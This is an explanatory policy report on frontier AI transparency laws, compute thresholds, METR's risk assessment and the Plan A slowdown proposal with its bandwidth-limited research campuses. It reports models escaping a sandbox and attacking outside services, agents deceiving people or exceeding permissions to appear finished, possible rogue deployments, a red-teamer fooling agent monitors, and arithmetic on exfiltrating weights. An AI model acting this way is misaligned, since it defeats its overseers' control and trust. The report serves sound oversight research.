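# Transparency in frontier AI development and its consequences for compute governance

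## What are transparency regimes and compute governance, and how are they linked?

Compute governance regulates artificial intelligence through rules about who may have the chips that supply its computing power ("compute"), where those chips are, and what work may run on them. A transparency regime is a set of rules about who may see what about an AI model's development, how soon, and with what access to the system. Either can exist without the other. A government can count chips without seeing any research code, and a company can publish its methods in a country that has no chip rules. But the two interact, because a model's capability depends on both chips and the methods for using them. Since methods are information that anyone can copy, unlike physical chips, a rule about who may see the research changes what a rule about chips can achieve.

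### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the technical inputs to such a model into data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text, images and other examples from which the model learns. Algorithms are the source code that specifies the model's design and training procedure, and compute carries out that procedure. Sastry and colleagues also count human talent as an input, because all of this takes skilled people.

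In outline, training starts with a network of connected numbers, called weights, which at first encode nothing useful. Chips run data through the network, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They then adjust the weights further, for instance using people's ratings of the model's answers. The result is a file of weights. Anyone who holds that file can run the model, which is called inference, without repeating the training, though running many copies still takes many chips.

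The compute used to train frontier models has grown very fast. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times more. He thought another increase of the same size was possible by 2030. A run that large would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents (H100e, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) and about 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people.

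Weights and algorithms are both information, but it makes sense to ask separately who may have the weights and who may see the research. A frontier model's weights fill a very large file, so guards have some chance of noticing it leave a building or a network, whereas a new training method may be just an idea that a researcher can carry out in memory.

### Why regulators look to the chips

Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on the physical nature of chips and on how the industry makes them. A chip in one data center is not available to another, whereas data, algorithms and weights are non-rival goods, which many people can use at once and copy at almost no cost. Frontier training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, usually in one place. A seller or a government can refuse a chip to a buyer, but nobody can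 take back an algorithm once it is public. Inspectors can also count chips and work out how much computation they can do.

The supply chain is also very narrow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), estimates that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Belfield compares the industry with nuclear technology, where governments have controlled exports for decades. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. On that measure, AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment, at least at the point of manufacture.

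Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use this control over hardware. It could see more of what AI developers are doing, for example through an international registry of chips or a requirement that cloud providers report large training jobs. It could steer chips toward some uses and countries and away from others. And it could enforce rules, for example with physical limits on how many chips can work together or a lock on risky training runs that opens only when several parties agree.

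Much of the regulation so far has used a simpler tool, the compute threshold. A developer whose training run exceeds a set number of FLOP must notify the government or accept extra testing. In September 2024, Belfield gave 10²⁶ FLOP as the figure that had become standard. He grants that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct, but developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, and by then someone may have stolen it. The amount of compute can be known in advance, so it serves as a stand-in for risk.

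But a chip count doesn't show how the chips are used. Of two data centers with the same number of chips, one may be running a model for customers while the other trains a model that an agreement forbids. To tell them apart, an inspector needs some information about the work itself. Compute verification is the set of methods by which one party checks another's claims about its chips and what runs on them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks some claims can be checked now or soon, including the amount of compute, its rough location, and its split between training and inference. The board also warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff", since even basic facts such as a site's location or capacity can reveal strategic information. Verification therefore raises transparency questions about how much inspectors may see and whom they may tell.

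### The four choices in a transparency regime

Transparency in AI companies involves at least four separate choices, although people often speak of it as a single quantity.

- Who sees? It could be a company's own government, a rival government, a few approved auditors, competing companies or the general public.
- What do they see? A summary of test results is one thing, and the code, the data, the records of failed experiments or the weights are others.
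- How soon? An outsider who learns of a training run before it starts can object to it. One who learns of it a year later can only draw lessons.
- May they only read, or also run experiments? A reader can check whether a company's argument hangs together. Someone with access to the model can test whether its premises are true.

The last choice matters most for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company argues that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon because it failed a particular test. An outside reader might suspect that the test was too easy, but only someone who can run the model on a harder test can find out.

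Three examples show how differently the choices can fall.

| Arrangement | Who sees | What they see | How soon | Read or experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety report | Everyone | The test results and descriptions that the company selects | Usually around the model's release | Read only |
| Resident auditor | One approved assessor or a small team | Close to what the company's staff see | While the work is going on | Both, if the terms allow it |
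| Public training logs | Everyone | Code, settings and the running record of training | Almost at once | Read only, unless outsiders can also buy time on the chips |

A safety report reaches the widest audience but contains the least detail. A resident auditor, which companies have begun to call an embedded evaluator, sees far more, but everyone else has to trust the auditor's judgment, and the auditor may owe the company a duty of confidence. Public logs give everyone the detail an auditor would see, but they also reveal the company's methods to anyone with a computer and the skill to use them. Safety reports and resident auditors need not reveal those methods to the public, and this difference is where transparency begins to affect chip policy.

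### Effective compute

The usual way to put chips and methods on one scale is a simple identity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the amount of computation the chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency is the compute that methods from a chosen base year would have needed to reach a given level of capability, divided by the compute that today's methods need. If the old methods needed 9×10²⁵ FLOP and the new ones need 3×10²⁵, efficiency is 3. Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed in the base year to get the same result. A developer that runs 10 times as many chips for the same length of time, with methods 3 times as efficient, has 30 times the effective compute.

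Algorithmic efficiency, the second factor, can improve a great deal without any new hardware. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the model architecture behind today's language models. Its inventors, who worked at Google, had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers. They published the design in 2017, which raised algorithmic efficiency for everyone, and OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, built their models on it.

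The identity is sound as accounting, but it simplifies by treating efficiency as a single number. A method may help a lot with mathematics but little with writing, or help only in very large training runs. Improvements in data are also usually counted as efficiency because the identity has no separate term for them. A claim that efficiency has tripled is therefore incomplete without the task and scale it applies to.

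Even so, the identity shows why limiting chips only partly limits effective compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade, or about quadrupled every year. If, for illustration, methods also improved by a factor of 3 a year, effective compute would grow twelvefold annually. If governments froze the amount of physical compute, effective compute would still triple every year, reaching 27 times its starting level after three years. Belfield acknowledges that his own proposals would be "much less motivating" if there were significant algorithmic improvements.

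Efficiency gains weaken thresholds in the same way. If methods become 3 times as efficient, a developer can match a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP with about 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP, and stay well below the reporting threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold, but only if it knows how efficient the best methods have become, and companies have commercial reasons to keep that secret. Openness about research helps compute governance partly by showing regulators how much capability a given amount of compute can currently produce.

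Openness also helps anyone with chips that the limits have missed. For example, if declared data centers hold 100 chips for every chip at a secret site, and their researchers triple efficiency but keep the method private, the declared side has 300 times the secret site's effective compute. Publishing the method returns the ratio to 100 to 1, because the secret site can then triple its own effective compute without acquiring more chips.

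How serious that is depends on the risk. A 100 to 1 ratio of compute is still a wide margin if the concern is that a cheat will overtake everyone else. But a hidden project could reach a dangerous level of capability while still far behind, and that risk depends on the absolute amount of compute it has.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen et al., July 2026) combines limits on chips with openness about research in unusual detail. It was published by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for *AI 2027*. In this year-by-year scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans at everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself, explains the mechanics in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries first take joint control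 of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because so few firms design or make them. They then trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them into data centers that both sides audit. Research data centers may train new models and run experiments, while inference data centers may only run approved models. Existing companies keep training models under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of top human experts and use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe. Each government regulates its own companies throughout, and nearly all the research is public.

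The authors call the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", and its numbers are their own estimates. As Alexander says, the story also assumes that America makes only good choices, while other countries act in their own interest and cheat when it benefits them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), writing up a podcast interview with Kokotajlo for the careers and research organization 80,000 Hours, report that the authors give the plan or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. They also report that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does happen. The scenario describes alternatives in less detail, including Plan S, a halt to large-scale AI research. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

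Plan A therefore counts one factor of effective compute, hardware, and publishes the other, algorithms. In the same discussion, one reader argued that limits on giant clusters are not enough if researchers may publish what they like, because someone will eventually publish a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is sufficient. He wanted Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories, and criminal penalties for spreading what they learned. An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, but he was open to them if there were political will and a way to limit the damage.

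Another participant asked what would stop either government from using the algorithm under the secretive version, since both would still know it and governments are the parties best able to run a hidden project. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad news, and said the main benefit he saw in secrecy was delay. He seems right about that, since keeping research from the public denies it to companies, smaller states and lone groups with spare chips. But secrecy does much less to restrain the two governments whose cheating the agreement exists to prevent, unless each can also keep its methods from the other's inspectors.

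## How much can outsiders see of frontier AI development today?

Most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from documents that the developers write. Laws in California and the European Union already require some of these documents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to take effect in 2027. Companies have also voluntarily given a few independent assessors more access than the American laws require.

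### What the law requires

California was the first American state to legislate, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It may redact material that would expose trade secrets or endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

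The state government receives somewhat more information than the public. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's public records law does not apply to these summaries and incident reports. From 2027, the office will publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents once a year.

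New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it wasn't specific enough. She signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is still stricter in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Their framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risk, whereas California only requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The state's Department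 of Financial Services can write further rules, so the requirements may grow without another vote in the legislature.

Illinois went further. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or making copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted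 copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks only whether the developer has done what the Act requires, which includes following its own framework, so a company could pass with a framework that sets its danger thresholds far too high. The developer also makes the redactions, even in the copy that the state agency and the Attorney General receive.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
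|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| What the public sees | Framework; risk summaries at release | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| What the state sees in confidence | Summaries on internal use, normally quarterly; incident reports | The same | The same |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
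| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means nearly every major developer in the world.

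The EU's AI Act gives officials more information than the American laws do. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of training compute, and provide it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of the model. Most of this information goes to officials, though, and the European public gets little more detail than the American public.

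### What outsiders learn late or not at all

The state laws tie public reports to deployment, which they define as making a model available to a third party for any purpose other than evaluation. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months, including for its own AI research, before it has to publish anything about it, though the state may get a summary in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) that deployment is the wrong trigger for reporting, because internal models can reach dangerous capability levels before they are available to the public.

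The duty to report incidents also has gaps. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its weights if nobody was hurt or killed as a result. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

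The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says in its August 2026 report on automated AI research that unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox in July. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, where developers share models. If an event like that causes no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, the developer has to decide whether the deception test applies, and a lawyer could argue either way.

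Employees are another possible source of information. All three states' rules depend partly on companies reporting honestly about themselves, and staff are often the only people who know when they don't. Illinois bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger or a breach of the Act, but the term includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who noticed something alarming might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

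The state laws don't require developers to disclose how much compute they used, which is the largest gap for compute governance. A transparency report must give a model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but it can omit the number of chips, their location, the training method and the total FLOP. New York's office and the Illinois agency could ask for these details in the statements that large developers file, since both can decide what those statements contain. Unless they do, an inspector checking compliance with a limit on chips would learn almost nothing from these filings.

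### How compute thresholds work

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their useful speed and by the training time. If an H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 of them running for 100 days come out just above the line:

30,000 chips × 4×10¹⁴ operations per second × 8.64×10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.04×10²⁶ operations

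A developer can calculate this total before training starts, and someone who knew about its chips could roughly check it. The total must include later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. If a developer uses 8×10²⁵ operations on the original run and 3×10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10²⁶, so the law covers its model.

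The definition doesn't count compute used to run a model after training. A model often does better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, or if many copies try the problem and a program picks the best answer. With enough chips for inference, a model trained just below the threshold may outperform one trained just above it. The definition also leaves out the experiments researchers ran to find a good training method, although these can take a great many chips.

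Gains in algorithmic efficiency also weaken the threshold, which is why ARI calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and wants regulators to adjust the number on a fixed cycle. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but compute use is growing, and Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, a fixed threshold will cover many models well behind the frontier, while a developer with unusually efficient methods could keep a near-frontier model below it. Raising the threshold would exclude the models that lag behind, but it would also make it easier for efficient developers to avoid coverage.

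Revenue separates large developers from the rest. A company with less than $500 million in sales has to publish only basic facts about a model, though it must still report critical incidents. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could therefore build one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a risk assessment. ARI's proposal would close this gap by basing the test on whether a developer spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year.

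California has planned for the definitions in SB 53 to go out of date. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favor a threshold based on compute over one based on tests of capability. But the reports that developers file under SB 53 don't have to describe their training methods, so the department will have to learn from other sources how much capability 10²⁶ operations can now produce.

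### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has had more access than any of the state laws would have given it. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals. Earlier assessments had usually covered one model around the time of its release. For the first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some unpublished information, such as how their staff used AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

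Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's assessment, explained in Planned Obsolescence how the team obtained that information. METR sent the companies a questionnaire, and every question had to relate obviously to misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. The team therefore had to plan its argument before seeing the evidence. METR asked whether the design of each company's models allowed them to reason in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said it did not. But the team couldn't ask the companies to describe their training process in detail, which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the occupants whether they know of any unlocked doors.

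Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR got them, and the companies could redact any information they had shared. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence behind the report. When redaction ended and the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed. Secrecy therefore made the assessment worse as well as slower. Cotra would like nearly all frontier research to be published, though she expects that governments will have to settle for something closer to third-party audits.

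METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the conclusions, which were more specific than anything in a typical safety report. Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible over the following months, and the OpenAI incident in July suggests the warning was reasonable.

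METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth. METR also found that when tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

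One reassuring argument is that today's models need to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching a plot. METR tested this partly by measuring models' performance on four benchmarks without written reasoning, but it also relied on the companies' word that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Cotra notes that several companies have reported accidentally training on their models' reasoning. Outsiders who have only the companies' statements can't tell how much difference those accidents made.

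METR's most direct evidence came from a single employee, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. He acted as a misbehaving model and tried to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, he would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered his notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. METR could not have established this with a questionnaire. But the employee had to keep the work from his own manager, and Cotra describes him keeping a poker face through their regular meetings.

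### The promise of embedded evaluators

Work like this may become routine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary, as are the two earlier promises. Illinois's audit, which starts in 2028, is the closest thing to a legal duty in the three states.

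A short public promise doesn't settle the terms that determine an embedded evaluator's value. METR's experience suggests that much depends on how many evaluators a company admits, whom they may consult, and who decides what they publish. One person with full access who can't discuss the findings with a colleague may miss things that a larger group with less access would catch. Evaluators who need the company's approval for every sentence may also struggle to publish bad news.

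### Three proposals for American law

Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* in July 2025, before any of the three states had enacted its law. It proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, certify that they were following it, and summarize their test results when they released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. Anthropic wanted light rules because methods for testing models go out of date within months. It also pointed out that companies could withdraw their voluntary disclosures at any time, which a law would prevent.

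California adopted most of this less than three months later, and Illinois has since replaced self-certification with an outside audit. A federal version would extend the duties across the country and might cover more companies. Anthropic suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. But outsiders would not learn much more about companies that the state laws already cover.

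ARI's blueprint would make much more of frontier AI development visible, though mostly to the federal government. ARI is especially concerned about companies using AI to automate their own research, since this could make capabilities advance faster than regulators can revise their standards. Covered developers would file confidential reports every quarter and report any material change in their research automation within four business days of discovering it. ARI modeled these requirements on the quarterly and event-driven reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports would rely mainly on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work in each category of research and the share of AI output that a person reviews. Companies could supplement these figures with their own estimates of how many hours of researchers'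 work the AI had done.

The public would see periodic aggregate reports and summaries in one category, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises large banks. They would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Illinois's auditor has no mandate to judge whether the framework is good enough, and ARI would never let the government delegate that judgment to a private firm.

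IFP wants companies and industry bodies to publish what they know about trends and risks in research automation. It also wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage those risks and how they intend their models to behave. Its report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found the evidence for some of the letter's claims hard to assess. For example, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend in capabilities, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. IFP concluded that open letters and private company studies are not enough to settle such questions.

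ARI's plan and IFP's differ mainly in who would see the data. Companies will report more candid numbers in a confidential filing than in a public one, and they will have less reason to fear helping competitors. But then only a few officials can spot errors, and METR's experience suggests that a small group misses a good deal. The two approaches are compatible, and it would make sense to publish broad trends while sending the detailed measures to a regulator. ARI's compute figures would be particularly useful because they would show for the first time how developers divide their chips between human-led and automated research. But only the US government would see those figures, so a Chinese government deciding whether to trust an American promise to slow down would see only the public summaries.

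### Today's regime on the four axes

The public sees the least, California's officials see slightly more, and a few assessors admitted by the companies see the most. Federal officials evidently see some models before release, since ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. The public and California's officials receive mostly summaries. Developers decide which tests to run, write up the results and make the redactions, under laws that set only loose limits. Training code, records of failed experiments and details of training methods stay inside the companies.

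The public usually learns about a model when it is released, which may be months after the company's own staff began to rely on it. California's Office of Emergency Services normally hears about internal use every quarter, but only if the company has assessed the risk. Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but almost all outsiders can only read about internal models. Testing an internal model, or a company's defenses against it, requires the company's permission, and in the spring of 2026 only one METR employee had permission to test those defenses from the inside.

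## What transparency arrangements could an international agreement use?

A slowdown agreement between the United States and China would need far more transparency than companies offer or laws require in 2026. Each government would have to know what the other country's chips were doing, including those training unreleased models. Plan A proposes a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and describes four ways to arrange the transparency this would require.

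Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer total research transparency, which makes nearly all the research public. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo named it as the deal's second principle, after buying time. Filtered transparency and algorithmic security keep more of the research secret, and would suit a government that feared covert projects more than bad regulation. The fourth option is a halt to large-scale research. The four options are easiest to compare by what may leave the site where the research happens.

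### What any option has to achieve

Plan A sets three requirements. The most basic is verification without trust. The American and Chinese governments must each see enough of how the other uses its chips to catch cheating, even if each assumes the other will cheat whenever it can. An agreement could meet this requirement without showing anything to the public, other countries or competing companies.

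The weights must also be safe from foreign intelligence services, because a stolen copy would greatly speed up a covert project and make misuse more likely. The authors don't think a leak would necessarily be fatal, but they expect this protection to become necessary once models match top human experts. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) suggests that engineers could provide it with purpose-built sites that divide the system into isolated parts and use data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. RAND thinks proven technology is enough to build such sites today, but it recommends them for national security and emergency response, a much smaller job than serving the public.

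The last requirement is that ordinary people can keep using frontier models. The paper describes this as perhaps the most important form of transparency, because people learn more about a model by trying it than from test results and general descriptions. Public use also makes the weights harder to protect, since a model with hundreds of millions of users has to run on a great many chips, and every site that holds a copy is another place from which to steal it. All three of the paper's options that permit new frontier training address this by separating research data centers from inference data centers.

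### Total research transparency

Ajeya Cotra gives a simple version of the rule in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. The public would be able to see roughly whatever an AI researcher can see, and run roughly whatever experiments a researcher can run. That covers training code, model designs and the curves that show how performance improves with scale. The main exception is the weights, which nobody would be allowed to view, including the researchers who trained them. Customer data and much of the training data would also stay secret.

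Research data centers are more dangerous than inference data centers because a company could use one to start an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Companies would still own and run their research centers, but several would have buildings on the same campus. American and Chinese auditors there, with the help of monitoring devices, would make sure that each company's chips logged their activity. Inference data centers would do most of the world's everyday AI work, such as running chatbots, agents and the models that control robots. People could send them any request, but only verified outputs of the approved models could leave.

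The logs from a research campus go into two internal databases, and a third database records what crosses the boundary.

- The opaque internal database holds the weights, the activations (intermediate numbers that a model calculates as it runs), some datasets and some hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training). No human can look at its contents directly.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, including all code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only people on the campus can read it directly.
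- The public database holds a copy of everything that enters or leaves the campus, with a log of what researchers do on the chips and what outsiders ask for. Anyone can read it.

Suppose a researcher working from home wants to know whether a new training method beats the old one. She sends her code to the campus, where the chips run the comparison. The new weights go into the opaque database, while the code and the loss curve, which tracks the model's errors during training, go into the transparent one. To see the curve, she has to bring it out over the campus's outgoing link. A copy then goes into the public database, where her competitors can read it as soon as she does. Someone who hadn't heard of the experiment could also find it by, for instance, asking an AI on the campus to search the internal records and write a short report on that line of research.

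The outgoing link deliberately has low bandwidth, so people who want data must bid for space on it in a continuous auction. A winning bidder chooses which data is released, but everyone gets a copy. This may lead to too little bidding, because each group would rather read what others have paid for. The auction also gives wealthy companies the most say over which records are released first.

Anyone may also buy time on the research chips, with the same access as the companies' own researchers. An academic could experiment on a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training) or follow the loss curve of a run in progress. Outsiders could therefore test a safety case as well as read it. Their budgets would still limit what they could do. A university group might afford to fine-tune a model, but it could hardly repeat a frontier training run. Public buyers would presumably face the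 same capability ceiling as companies, since otherwise buying compute would be an easy way around the agreement.

A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that nobody can undo publication. Governments that regretted publishing methods could keep future ones secret but could not recall those already out, whereas governments that began with secrecy could publish later. Since people who have thought hard about AI disagree on whether openness or secrecy is safer, the participant preferred a policy that governments can amend. This seems a good reason to introduce publication in steps. It is a weaker reason to keep methods secret permanently, because a mistake that a closed group fails to notice may also be permanent.

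### What a limit of one megabyte a second protects

Plan A's authors would limit the outgoing link to about 1 megabyte a second. Over longer periods, that adds up to:

1 megabyte per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 86 gigabytes a day

86.4 gigabytes per day × 365 days ≈ 31.5 terabytes a year

The link is fast enough for ideas to get out easily. If a page of plain text takes 3,000 bytes, it can carry almost 29 million pages a day, and it can send 100 megabytes of code in under two minutes. The limit is meant to protect the weights, and the proposal accepts that the public will learn almost all algorithms immediately.

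How well it does so depends on the size of the model. A 2-terabyte file, enough for a trillion weights at two bytes each, would take 23 days to send using the whole link. A petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes, would take 32 years. Scott Alexander, speaking for himself and not for the AI Futures Project, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that getting the weights out over the network "would take decades". Even two decades at full speed implies a file of about 630 terabytes, or some 315 trillion weights. The largest models of the late 2030s could conceivably be that big, but for a model of a trillion weights, the claim overstates the time by a factor of more than 300.

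A thief probably could not use the whole link, which makes the estimate of "decades" more plausible. Other people are bidding for space on the link and everything sent over it ends up in a public database, so someone who bought all of it for three weeks to move an unreadable file would attract attention. If a thief could use only 1 percent of the traffic without being noticed, moving 2 terabytes would take a little over six years. At 0.3 percent, it would take about 21 years. So "decades" is right for a trillion-weight model only if monitoring keeps hidden traffic to a few thousandths of the total. A thief could also shorten the time by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller and the model somewhat worse. If ten campuses each had their own link and a copy of the same weights, a thief who could use all ten would need only a tenth of the time.

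The design combines the limit with other safeguards. Guards search people entering or leaving for USB drives and similar devices. AI models from other companies and countries monitor the models on the campus and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Teams of people, along with AI models acting as a hostile system, keep looking for security flaws. Alexander lists these measures as ways to stop a model from escaping, but most of them would also hinder spies. The opaque database helps too, since an employee who can't open the weights file has more trouble copying it.

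The weights do have one fast way out of the campus, because finished models have to reach the inference data centers. Those centers can't work with a limit of 1 megabyte a second. If a million people at once each received 100 bytes of text a second, or roughly 16 words, a center would send out 100 megabytes a second. A 2-terabyte file hidden in that traffic would equal less than six hours of it. Protection there depends on checking that everything leaving the building is the output of an approved model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a system that could trace each pass of data through a model to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran. If such checks fail, the narrow link at the research campus won't help much, because a thief would steal the weights from an inference center instead.

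### Which uses of AI leave a record

Plan A sorts uses of models into three risk tiers, each with its own rules on where the models run and what records they leave.

| Risk tier | Typical uses | Where the model runs | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | AI research | Research data center, on chips that monitors have verified as running inference only | Full logs, with special controls on what the model can do |
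| High | Building robots, AI chips or chip-making machines; research relevant to engineered pandemics | Inference data center | A compulsory log of everything the model does |
| Lower | Chatbots and most work in fields such as medicine, law and architecture | Inference data center | None required, if the model is behind the frontier |

The strictest rules apply to AI research because a model doing it needs direct access to the research chips. Keeping such models on the research campus puts them under the tightest security. Nobody could rent a frontier model from an inference center and use it to develop its successor.

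The proposal is meant to give ordinary users as much privacy as possible. The provider can run a lower-risk model with zero data retention, so it keeps no record of the conversation. The model can still refuse a request, and automatic filters still look for misuse during the conversation. But only models behind the frontier get true zero data retention, so a lawyer who wants the best model available has to accept that some record may survive.

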